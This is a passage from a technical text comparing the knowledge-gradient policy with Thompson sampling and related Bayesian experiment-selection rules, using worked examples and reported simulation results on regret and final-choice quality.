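σ²/(n/2) + σ²/(n/2) = 4σ²/n.

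Each measurement of C is a direct observation of the difference between A and B, with the same noise, so the variance after n measurements is σ²/n. One measurement of C therefore gives as much information about the difference as four measurements split evenly between A and B. The knowledge-gradient policy takes advantage of this, because measuring C still gives the steepest slope for the difference. The top-two rule stops measuring C once C can no longer be the best, even though C is still useful for learning which of A and B is better.

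Russo's theorem doesn't conflict with this, because it assumes a prior with a positive density over every combination of values within fixed limits. Under such a prior, each alternative can have any value in that range, whatever the values of the others. A linear model with more alternatives than coefficients violates this assumption because the values of some alternatives determine the values of others, as A and B determine C here.

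Russo discusses linear models as a possible extension and warns that the top-two rules may be wasteful when many alternatives are nearly identical. In the drug problem, the leader and the challenger might differ only in a substituent that hardly matters. Russo suggests redrawing the challenger until the angle between its feature vector and the leader's exceeds a threshold. This makes the two more different, but the challenger must still be the best alternative under some posterior draw. The experimenter also has to choose the threshold, as well as the bias of the coin that decides which of the two to measure.

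Whether the knowledge-gradient policy keeps an advantage over top-two Thompson sampling depends on the structure of the problem. If each measurement informs only about its own alternative, the knowledge-gradient policy may have no advantage, and top-two Thompson sampling is better in the long run. When alternatives share coefficients, the knowledge-gradient policy can exploit informative alternatives that top-two Thompson sampling ignores. But if the alternatives likely to be the best are also the most informative, the two policies will make similar measurements.

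### A direct test with yes-or-no outcomes

Wang, Wang and Powell (2017), in *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decision Making for Expensive Cost Functions*, compared the knowledge-gradient policy directly with Thompson sampling. In their problems, each measurement is a success or a failure, as when a laboratory tries to produce nanotubes with a single wall and sometimes gets double-walled ones. The probability of success is

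1 / (1 + exp(−x'w)),

where x is the feature vector and w is a vector of unknown coefficients. The logit of the success probability is therefore linear in the features, as in the Red Cross model. There is no separate noise variance to learn, because the success probability also determines how much the outcomes vary.

An exact Bayesian update isn't available for this model, so Wang and colleagues approximate the belief with a normal distribution after each outcome. They focus on versions that keep the variances of the coefficients and drop the covariances, which saves computation but loses some information. In the Red Cross example, the plain letter was useful as a control only because of the covariances.

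The experiments compared the knowledge-gradient policy with Thompson sampling, random measurement, expected improvement, two methods from active learning (the study of which examples to label when training a classifier), and an upper-confidence-bound policy, which favors alternatives with high optimistic estimates. They used artificial problems and seven real data sets, including sonar signals, types of glass, blood donations and failures of a climate model. Every policy made 30 measurements per run and used the same updating method. Within each run, all the policies shared the same pregenerated outcomes, which reduces the effect of chance on the comparison.

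Averaged over 100 runs, the knowledge-gradient policy had the lowest opportunity cost in most cases, particularly after few measurements. In the other cases, at least one rival did as well or better. Thompson sampling generally did quite well but was behind early on. Wang and colleagues present these differences as curves and describe them in words, so the results support a ranking better than any estimate of how many measurements the knowledge-gradient policy saves.

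Wang and colleagues drew the true coefficients from the policy's own prior on the artificial problems, but on the real data sets they perturbed coefficients fitted to the data, which is a slightly harder test. The policy's advantage therefore doesn't seem to need a perfectly matched prior. But they simulated all the outcomes, including those for the real data sets, from the same kind of logistic model that the policies assumed, so the experiments don't show how the policies perform when that model is wrong.

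In single runs on small artificial problems, the knowledge-gradient policy identified the best alternative after three measurements with two features and 200 alternatives, and after ten with three features and 300 alternatives. The policy tended to measure alternatives near the edge of the range, where the features are large and a measurement gives more information about the coefficients. The best alternative was also near the edge, so Thompson sampling would tend to measure there too. Informative and promising alternatives largely coincided in these problems, which may be why Thompson sampling did reasonably well.

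The next table sets out what the three experiments cover.

| Experiment | Belief model | Noise | Runs | Knowledge gradient | Thompson sampling | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russo, five alternatives | Independent | Yes-or-no outcomes | 100 | Omitted | Standard and top-two | Omitted |
| Russo, fourteen problems | Independent | Yes-or-no outcomes, or normal with known variance | 400 per problem | Omitted | Top-two only | Omitted |
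| Wang and colleagues | Linear in the logit | Yes-or-no outcomes | 100 | Included | Standard only | Omitted |

None of them uses normal measurements with an unknown variance, and none includes both the knowledge-gradient policy and the top-two rule. The third unfortunately omits the greedy rule, so it can't show how much sharing coefficients reduces that rule's risk of getting stuck.

### When the difference is small

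With only two alternatives, the knowledge-gradient policy is optimal for every budget, but it may not be much better than other policies. Suppose both alternatives have independent standard normal priors, the noise variance is 1 and the budget is two measurements. The knowledge-gradient policy measures each alternative once, and the expected value of the final choice is 0.399. The greedy rule, Thompson sampling, top-two sampling with a fair coin and random measurement each give 0.362, about 9 percent less.

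These four policies tie exactly because the value of the second measurement depends on how far apart the two estimates are, not on which is higher. A good first result and an equally bad one are equally likely. The greedy policy repeats the first alternative after the good result and switches after the bad one. Thompson sampling chooses at random, but its probabilities of repeating after the two results add up to one. So at every distance between the estimates, all four policies repeat the first alternative half the time on average.

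The difference may also be small at the start of a larger problem. If all beliefs are independent and have equal variances, no alternative has a larger factor than the leader, so the greedy choice is as good as any for a single measurement.

### When the knowledge gradient loses

A wrong model can hurt the knowledge-gradient policy more than Thompson sampling. In the factory example, suppose one unit of the additive raises profit to 11, so it should replace the present process. The model assumes that three units have three times the effect of one, or 6. But large amounts of the additive clog the machine, so three units have an effect of only 1.5.

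The knowledge-gradient policy selects the three-unit process for its information, and keeps selecting it because its slope stays the steepest throughout the campaign. The estimated effect of one unit therefore approaches 0.5, although the true effect is 2. With more measurements, the experimenter becomes more confident that the one-unit process is worth 9.5 and keeps the present process, at an opportunity cost of 1. A Thompson sampler practically never tries three units. When the draws favor the additive, the experimenter tries one unit, which is the process actually under consideration, and with enough measurements will usually find that it is better than the present process. A greedy experimenter never tries the additive, and so also wrongly keeps the present process.

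An experimenter who doubts the model could restrict measurements to alternatives near the likely best ones, or reserve part of the budget for measuring the leading candidates directly.

An overconfident prior has a different effect. Suppose one alternative has a known value of 0 and another has an estimate of −1. If the second alternative's standard deviation is truly 1, a Thompson sampler measures it 16 percent of the time. If the experimenter mistakenly believes the standard deviation is 1/3, the probability falls to about 0.1 percent, and a campaign of 50 measurements will probably never include it. The knowledge-gradient policy selects it every time in both cases, because its knowledge-gradient factor is positive and the known alternative's is zero. The mistaken belief makes the positive factor much too small, but that doesn't matter here because the policy only compares the factors with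 one another. With several unknown alternatives, an overconfident belief about one of them can lead either policy to neglect it.

With yes-or-no outcomes, the knowledge-gradient policy can permanently ignore an option that Thompson sampling would try. In the earlier medical example, both treatments have a factor of zero, so a doctor who breaks ties in favor of treatment A never tries treatment B. Thompson sampling would try B about 8 percent of the time at first. Never trying B does little harm here, since perfect knowledge of B would raise the expected success rate of the final choice by only 0.4 percentage points. Breaking ties at random fixes this particular problem, because the doctor would then try B half of the time.

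The proof by Wang and colleagues that the policy finds the best alternative relies on the policy eventually selecting alternatives uniformly at random. They argue that this happens because every factor approaches zero. That doesn't follow, because factors can all approach zero while one remains a thousand times larger than another. For independent normal alternatives, the long-run proportions are unequal, so an experimenter with a very large budget shouldn't expect the policy to start choosing alternatives at random.

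Thompson sampling also takes less computation. With thirty freely combined yes-or-no features, a Thompson sampler draws 31 coefficients and includes the features whose coefficients are positive. The knowledge-gradient policy has to search a billion designs for the one with the largest factor, or use an approximation and an optimization solver. The charity can easily wait for the solver if each measurement is a mailing that takes a month. But if each measurement is a simulation that takes a millisecond, a Thompson sampler could make thousands of measurements in the time the knowledge-gradient policy takes to choose one.

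Thompson sampling is also easier to use when measurements run in parallel. A chemist who must order ten compounds before seeing any results can make ten separate draws from the belief, which usually give several different compounds. The knowledge-gradient policy as defined would select the same compound ten times, since the belief doesn't change until a result arrives. To choose a useful batch with it, the chemist would have to calculate the value of the ten results together, and the surprise would no longer be a single random number.

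## Comparison when every measurement also earns its reward

When each measurement is also a treatment or a sale, the experimenter wants to maximize the total reward over the campaign. Researchers usually propose Thompson sampling for this setting. They score policies by cumulative regret, which is the difference between the true value of the best alternative and the true value of the one measured, summed over all rounds.

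A policy with low cumulative regret also makes a reasonable final choice. After T rounds the experimenter knows more than in any earlier round, so choosing the leader then is on average at least as good as any earlier measurement. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* proves that the expected opportunity cost of the final choice is therefore at most the expected cumulative regret divided by T. A policy that makes a good final choice can still have high cumulative regret, because it may find the best alternative through many bad measurements.

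### Adding the present reward

Suppose m rounds will follow the present one, and pretend again that the present measurement is the last one that teaches anything. The experimenter measures x, earns x'θ on average, updates the belief, and then uses the leading alternative in all m remaining rounds. The expected total is

x'θ + m · E[max over z of z'θ' after measuring x] = x'θ + m · (V(S) + KG(x)).

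The term m · V(S) is the same for every x, so the experimenter should measure the alternative with the largest

x'θ + m · KG(x).

Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier published this online rule in 2012. It uses the same knowledge-gradient factor as before, so the Student-t formula for unknown noise still applies. In the last round m is zero, so the rule is greedy. When m is very large, the current estimates hardly matter and the rule selects the alternative with the largest factor, as it would if only the final choice earned a reward.

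With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward k rounds from now is worth only γ^k as much as a reward today. The multiplier m then becomes

γ + γ² + … + γ^m = γ(1 − γ^m)/(1 − γ),

or γ/(1 − γ) if the campaign never ends. A γ of 0.9 gives a multiplier of 9, and 0.99 gives 99.

The alternatives are again A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 1). Their estimates are 1.0, 0.8 and −0.2, and their Student-t factors are 0.341, 0.264 and 0.529.

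| Rounds to follow | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 17.7 | 13.7 | 25.7 | C |
| 7 | 3.39 | 2.65 | 3.51 | C |
| 6 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 2.98 | A |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.20 | A |

Measuring C instead of A lowers the immediate expected reward by 1.2, and the better information takes seven further rounds to make up that loss. In an endless discounted campaign, the choice switches from A to C when γ exceeds about 0.865.

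In the factory example, the rule's choice changes twice as the number of remaining rounds grows. The present process earns 10, one unit of additive is expected to earn 9, and three units are expected to lose 20. The rule keeps the present process if at most 5 rounds follow, tries one unit if 6 to 181 follow, and tries three units if more follow. The second change is a mistake, because nine trials of one unit would give as much information about the additive as one trial of three units, and would reduce expected profit by 9 instead of 30. Even allowing for the delay in learning, the nine small trials come out ahead by about 18. The rule misses this plan because it is calculated as if learning stops after one measurement.

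### Tests against the Gittins index

When the alternatives are independent and the campaign is endless with discounted rewards, the optimal policy gives each alternative a Gittins index, which depends only on the belief about that alternative, and always uses the one with the highest index. The index equals the estimated value plus a bonus for what the experimenter may still learn. The online rule also adds a bonus, m · KG(x), to the estimated value, so one can judge it by how closely its bonuses match those in the Gittins index.

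Gittins indices are hard to compute, so Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier compared their online rule with an approximation by Chick and Gans. The rule did well against both the approximation and a range of other heuristics on problems with normal rewards. Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016), in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, reviewed these experiments and found the comparison less than ideal. The campaigns had 50 rounds and no discounting, but the approximation needs a discount factor, which Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier had to tune. Handling correlated beliefs is supposedly the rule's main advantage, but their results with such beliefs were mixed.

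Edwards and colleagues then ran tests on ten alternatives with standard normal priors. With γ = 0.9 and precise measurements, the Chick–Gans approximation lost more than 38 percent of the optimal reward, so beating it is weak evidence that a policy is good. The online rule was competitive with better approximations but not consistently best. It did well when one measurement was precise enough to remove much of the uncertainty, and worst when the noise variance was between one and ten times the prior variance. In that range, useful learning takes several measurements, but the rule accounts for only one. Without discounting, and with equal noise and prior variances, the leading policies were hard to tell apart over campaigns of up to 400 rounds.

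In their test of correlated beliefs, the covariance between alternatives i and j was exp(−λ(i − j)²), so nearby alternatives tended to have similar values. One version of the rule used the full envelope calculation. The other updated every estimate correctly but chose measurements as if the alternatives were uncorrelated. More surprisingly, the full version clearly did worse over 40,000 simulated campaigns, although it takes far more computation. Frazier and colleagues had found that the full version does better when only the final choice counts.

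Edwards and colleagues could not explain this, but they suggest that a policy's ordinary errors can mask the effect of correlations. If a policy already explores too much, any change that makes it greedier may help. The result may not hold for a large linear model, because their test had only ten alternatives and they expect ignoring correlations to hurt performance more when there are many. The test also had nothing like alternative C, whose value is the difference between the values of two others. In that example, the shortcut that treats alternatives as unrelated measures A first, however many rounds remain.

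### Choices that are worse on both counts

The online rule is meant to balance present reward against information, but Edwards and colleagues show that with some kinds of outcomes it can select an alternative that offers less of both. They call an alternative dominated if there is another with a higher estimate that the experimenter knows less about. For independent alternatives in an endless discounted campaign, an optimal policy never measures a dominated one.

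Suppose treatment 1 has a Beta(1, 3) belief, with a mean success rate of 25 percent, and treatment 2 has a Beta(1, 4) belief, with a mean of 20 percent. Treatment 2 is dominated. If treatment 1 fails, its estimate falls to 20 percent, which only ties with treatment 2, so no result for treatment 1 would make switching worthwhile. Its factor is zero. If treatment 2 succeeds, its estimate rises to 33 percent and it takes the lead, so its factor is

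0.20 × (0.333 − 0.25) = 0.0167.

With more than three rounds to follow, this outweighs the difference of 0.05 in present reward, and the rule selects treatment 2.

If treatment 2 then succeeds, it has the highest estimate, 33 percent, but its factor is now zero, while treatment 1 has a factor of 0.0167. With more than five rounds still to follow, the rule switches away from treatment 2. An optimal policy always stays with an alternative after it succeeds.

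Skewed outcomes cause the problem. A leader's factor depends on how far a bad result could lower its estimate, while a rival's depends on how far a good result could raise its own. When success rates are below one half, a success moves an estimate further than a failure does, which favors the rivals. The problem disappears when outcomes are normal, because they are symmetric. It also disappears for independent alternatives with a shared unknown noise variance, because the Student-t distribution is symmetric too.

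Edwards and colleagues warn that low success rates are common in direct mail and web advertising. In their simulations with γ = 0.98, the online rule performed worse as they lowered the expected success rates, until even the greedy rule beat it. The Red Cross model avoids this problem by treating a whole mailing as one measurement and assuming normal noise in its logit. A charity that chose each letter separately and recorded only whether it brought a donation would face the problem.

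They propose three corrections:

- Non-dominated KG applies the online rule but forbids dominated alternatives.
- Positive KG changes the leader's factor. If the leader is ahead of its best rival by some gap, the factor becomes the expected amount by which its new estimate exceeds the old one plus that gap. Both leader and rivals then get credit for good results.
- The KG index considers each alternative on its own, against an imaginary alternative with a known value c. The index is the value of c at which one-step reasoning is indifferent between the two.

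In the example, positive KG raises the factor of treatment 1 from zero to 0.025, more than that of treatment 2, so treatment 1 wins at every horizon. With a multiplier of 10, the KG indices are 0.36 and 0.29. (The closed formula that Edwards and colleagues print for yes-or-no outcomes has a slip. It gives treatment 1 an index of 0.54, although even a success would raise its estimate only to 0.40.)

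With uniform priors, the first two corrections helped when there were two alternatives but made almost no difference when there were ten, because at least one of the ten usually has a success rate above one half. With exponentially distributed rewards, the KG index did best. Positive KG beat non-dominated KG, so the bias also causes errors when no alternative is dominated.

The rule has a subtler fault when rewards are normally distributed. Its bonuses respond too little to how well the experimenter already knows each alternative, so it explores too much in some states and too little in others. It may even drop an alternative after a result that raised that alternative's Gittins index.

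Thompson sampling did much worse in these experiments. With uniform priors and γ from 0.9 to 0.99, it lost 1.3 to 4 percent of the optimal reward with two alternatives and 6 to 15 percent with ten. Its random choices reduce the early rewards, which discounting weights most heavily. Its losses were smallest at γ = 0.99.

### Thompson sampling over longer campaigns

Russo and Van Roy tested undiscounted campaigns, some with 1,000 rounds or more. They also proposed a third policy, information-directed sampling. For each alternative, the experimenter calculates two numbers: the expected regret from using it now, and the expected drop in the entropy of the belief about which alternative is best. The experimenter then chooses the measurement probabilities that minimize

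(average expected regret)² / (average information gain).

The best probabilities never need to be positive for more than two alternatives. Like the knowledge-gradient policy, this policy can select an alternative that has no chance of being the best, if measuring it reveals enough about the others. A variant that needs less computation replaces the entropy calculation with a variance, which measures how much an alternative's expected reward varies with which alternative is best.

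The table gives the mean cumulative regret over 2,000 simulated campaigns (500 for KG(*) in the linear problem). The first row uses the entropy version of information-directed sampling, and the other two use the variance version. KG(*) here is the online variant that considers measuring one alternative any number of times before settling on whichever alternative then looks best.

| Problem | Information-directed | Thompson | Online knowledge gradient | KG(*) |
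|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 independent alternatives, yes-or-no outcomes | 18.0 | 28.1 | 51.0 | 18.4 |
| 10 independent alternatives, normal outcomes | 58.4 | 69.1 | 65.5 | 50.3 |
| 30 alternatives, linear model with 5 coefficients | 29.2 | 38.0 | 33.2 | 30.0 |

With yes-or-no outcomes, the online rule did far worse than Thompson sampling. With independent normal outcomes, its mean was slightly lower, but the difference was about the size of the sampling error. In the linear problem it was clearly better, by about 13 percent. Both knowledge-gradient rules have some advantage because they, unlike Thompson sampling, are given the number of rounds remaining. The noise variance was known in the linear problem, so the experiment didn't test the Student-t version.

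The two rules also differ greatly in risk, which the averages don't show. With independent normal outcomes, the online rule had a median regret of 26, compared with 62 for Thompson sampling, but its 95th percentile was 283, compared with 126. In the linear problem, the online rule's median was 24, compared with 34 for Thompson sampling, and its 95th percentile was 94, compared with 67. In these two problems, an experimenter who runs one campaign will therefore probably do better with the online rule, but with a higher risk of a very bad outcome.

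The ranking also depends on the length of the campaign. In the linear problem, the online rule had slightly lower regret than information-directed sampling over 10, 25 and 50 rounds. Its regret was higher at 75 rounds, and by 500 rounds it was 43.0, compared with 34.7 for information-directed sampling. This helps reconcile the results with those of Edwards and colleagues, whose discounting gave most of the weight to early rounds.

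### Stopping too early

Russo and Van Roy explain the bad campaigns with a simple case. One alternative is known to succeed half the time. The other has a 20 percent chance of having a 75 percent success rate, and otherwise its rate is 25 percent. Its estimated success rate is therefore 35 percent, and one success would raise the estimate only to 46 percent. No single result can change the choice, so the factor is zero and the rule uses the known alternative forever. The expected regret stays at 0.05 per round.

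Two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 60 percent, which is enough to change the choice. The two trials lower expected reward by 0.30. Over 1,000 rounds, switching after two successes and otherwise returning to the known alternative yields a net gain of about 15.

The doctor in the earlier example was in the same trap, although only the final choice counted there. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) reports that this trap can occur often when people give yes-or-no judgments, even if the leading group is far from certain. When only the final choice counts, normally distributed noise prevents it, because every useful measurement then has a positive factor.

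Under cumulative reward, however, the factor times the number of remaining rounds must exceed the immediate loss. In the earlier example, an alternative with an estimate of −1 and very noisy measurements is compared with a known alternative worth 0. One measurement is worth 4 × 10⁻²⁶, so the online rule would try the uncertain alternative only in a campaign of more than 10²⁵ rounds. Yet in a campaign of 10,000 rounds, measuring it 100 times and then choosing would gain about 150 on average. The S-shaped value of information therefore stops exploration altogether here, although it is harmless in this example when only the final choice counts.

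KG(*) fixes both examples and removes most of the damage in the table, but it fails when different measurements are useful only in combination. Russo and Van Roy describe a linear model where exactly one of d coefficients is 1 and the rest are 0. The alternatives are equal mixtures of any group of features, plus an outside option whose reward is always ½. Measuring a mixture of half the features reveals which half contains the 1, so about log₂ d measurements are enough to find it. But learning which half doesn't immediately make any mixture better than the outside option, so the knowledge-gradient factor of that measurement is zero. In a long campaign the online rule tests the features one by one. With 1,024 features, it needs about 500 measurements on average, while information-directed sampling needs 10. KG(*) makes the same choices as the ordinary rule because, without noise, repeating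 a measurement adds nothing.

This prior is far from normal-gamma, under which any one measurement could move the estimates by any amount. It still shows why Russo and Van Roy prefer to reward progress toward identifying the best alternative, even when that progress doesn't yet change the decision. They also prove a regret bound for their policy. For a linear model with r coefficients and rewards within a range of 1, the expected regret over T rounds is at most

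√(½ · H · r · T),

where H is the entropy of the initial belief about which alternative is best. The same bound holds for Thompson sampling, while the knowledge gradient has no general guarantee of this kind. The bound is loose for short campaigns, though. With 100,000 compounds and 51 coefficients, it can exceed the largest possible regret until about 294 rounds have passed.

Computation time also matters when decisions must be quick. For a linear problem with 100 alternatives and 30 coefficients, Thompson sampling took about 0.0001 seconds per decision, the online rule 0.017, information-directed sampling 0.08 and KG(*) 2.1.

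### Linear models and one-step rules in 2026

The more recent *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* (2026) bears on the comparison less directly. It analyzes greedy selection and Thompson sampling when the coefficients have a symmetric normal prior, the feature vectors are random, and the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of coefficients. Greedy selection attains the best possible regret in the limit. Thompson sampling's regret in a given round is up to twice as high, and approaches that bound in long campaigns. In such problems, an exploration bonus, including the knowledge gradient's, can reduce total regret only by a vanishing fraction. The theorem doesn't cover a charity with four letters and three coefficients, where greedy selection can keep a harmful card in the letter indefinitely.

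*Delightful Exploration* (Osband, 2026) tests a mostly greedy policy that explores an alternative only when its expected improvement multiplied by its surprisal reaches a fixed threshold. Surprisal is larger the less likely the near-greedy policy is to choose that alternative. On linear problems with 100 alternatives, this policy had lower regret than Thompson sampling at every number of coefficients and every noise level tested. The paper doesn't compare it with the knowledge gradient, which also explores only when the gain makes up for the immediate reward given up.

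The knowledge-gradient factor and expected improvement differ in how they value information about other alternatives. Osband proves that the factor is never larger than expected improvement when alternatives are independent. In a linear model it can be larger. For example, alternative C has a factor of 0.529, but its expected improvement over the present leader is 0.285. With the settings in Osband's experiments, an alternative qualifies for exploration only if its expected improvement is at least 0.01, so the informative three-unit process in the factory would never qualify.

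*Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design* (2026) tests a close relative of the knowledge gradient. Its one-step lookahead rule draws candidate designs by Thompson sampling and picks the one that should leave the smallest regret after the next result. In simulations, this rule, information-directed sampling and a rule that maximizes information gain all made significantly better final choices than ordinary Thompson sampling, with no significant differences among the three. But over 1,000 runs of one design problem, the lookahead rule had a higher cumulative regret than ordinary Thompson sampling, because it incurred high regret in the early rounds to gain information. Information-directed sampling had the lowest cumulative regret. The lookahead rule ignores the reward of the present measurement, which Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier's online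 rule adds, so its high cumulative regret is not evidence against their rule.
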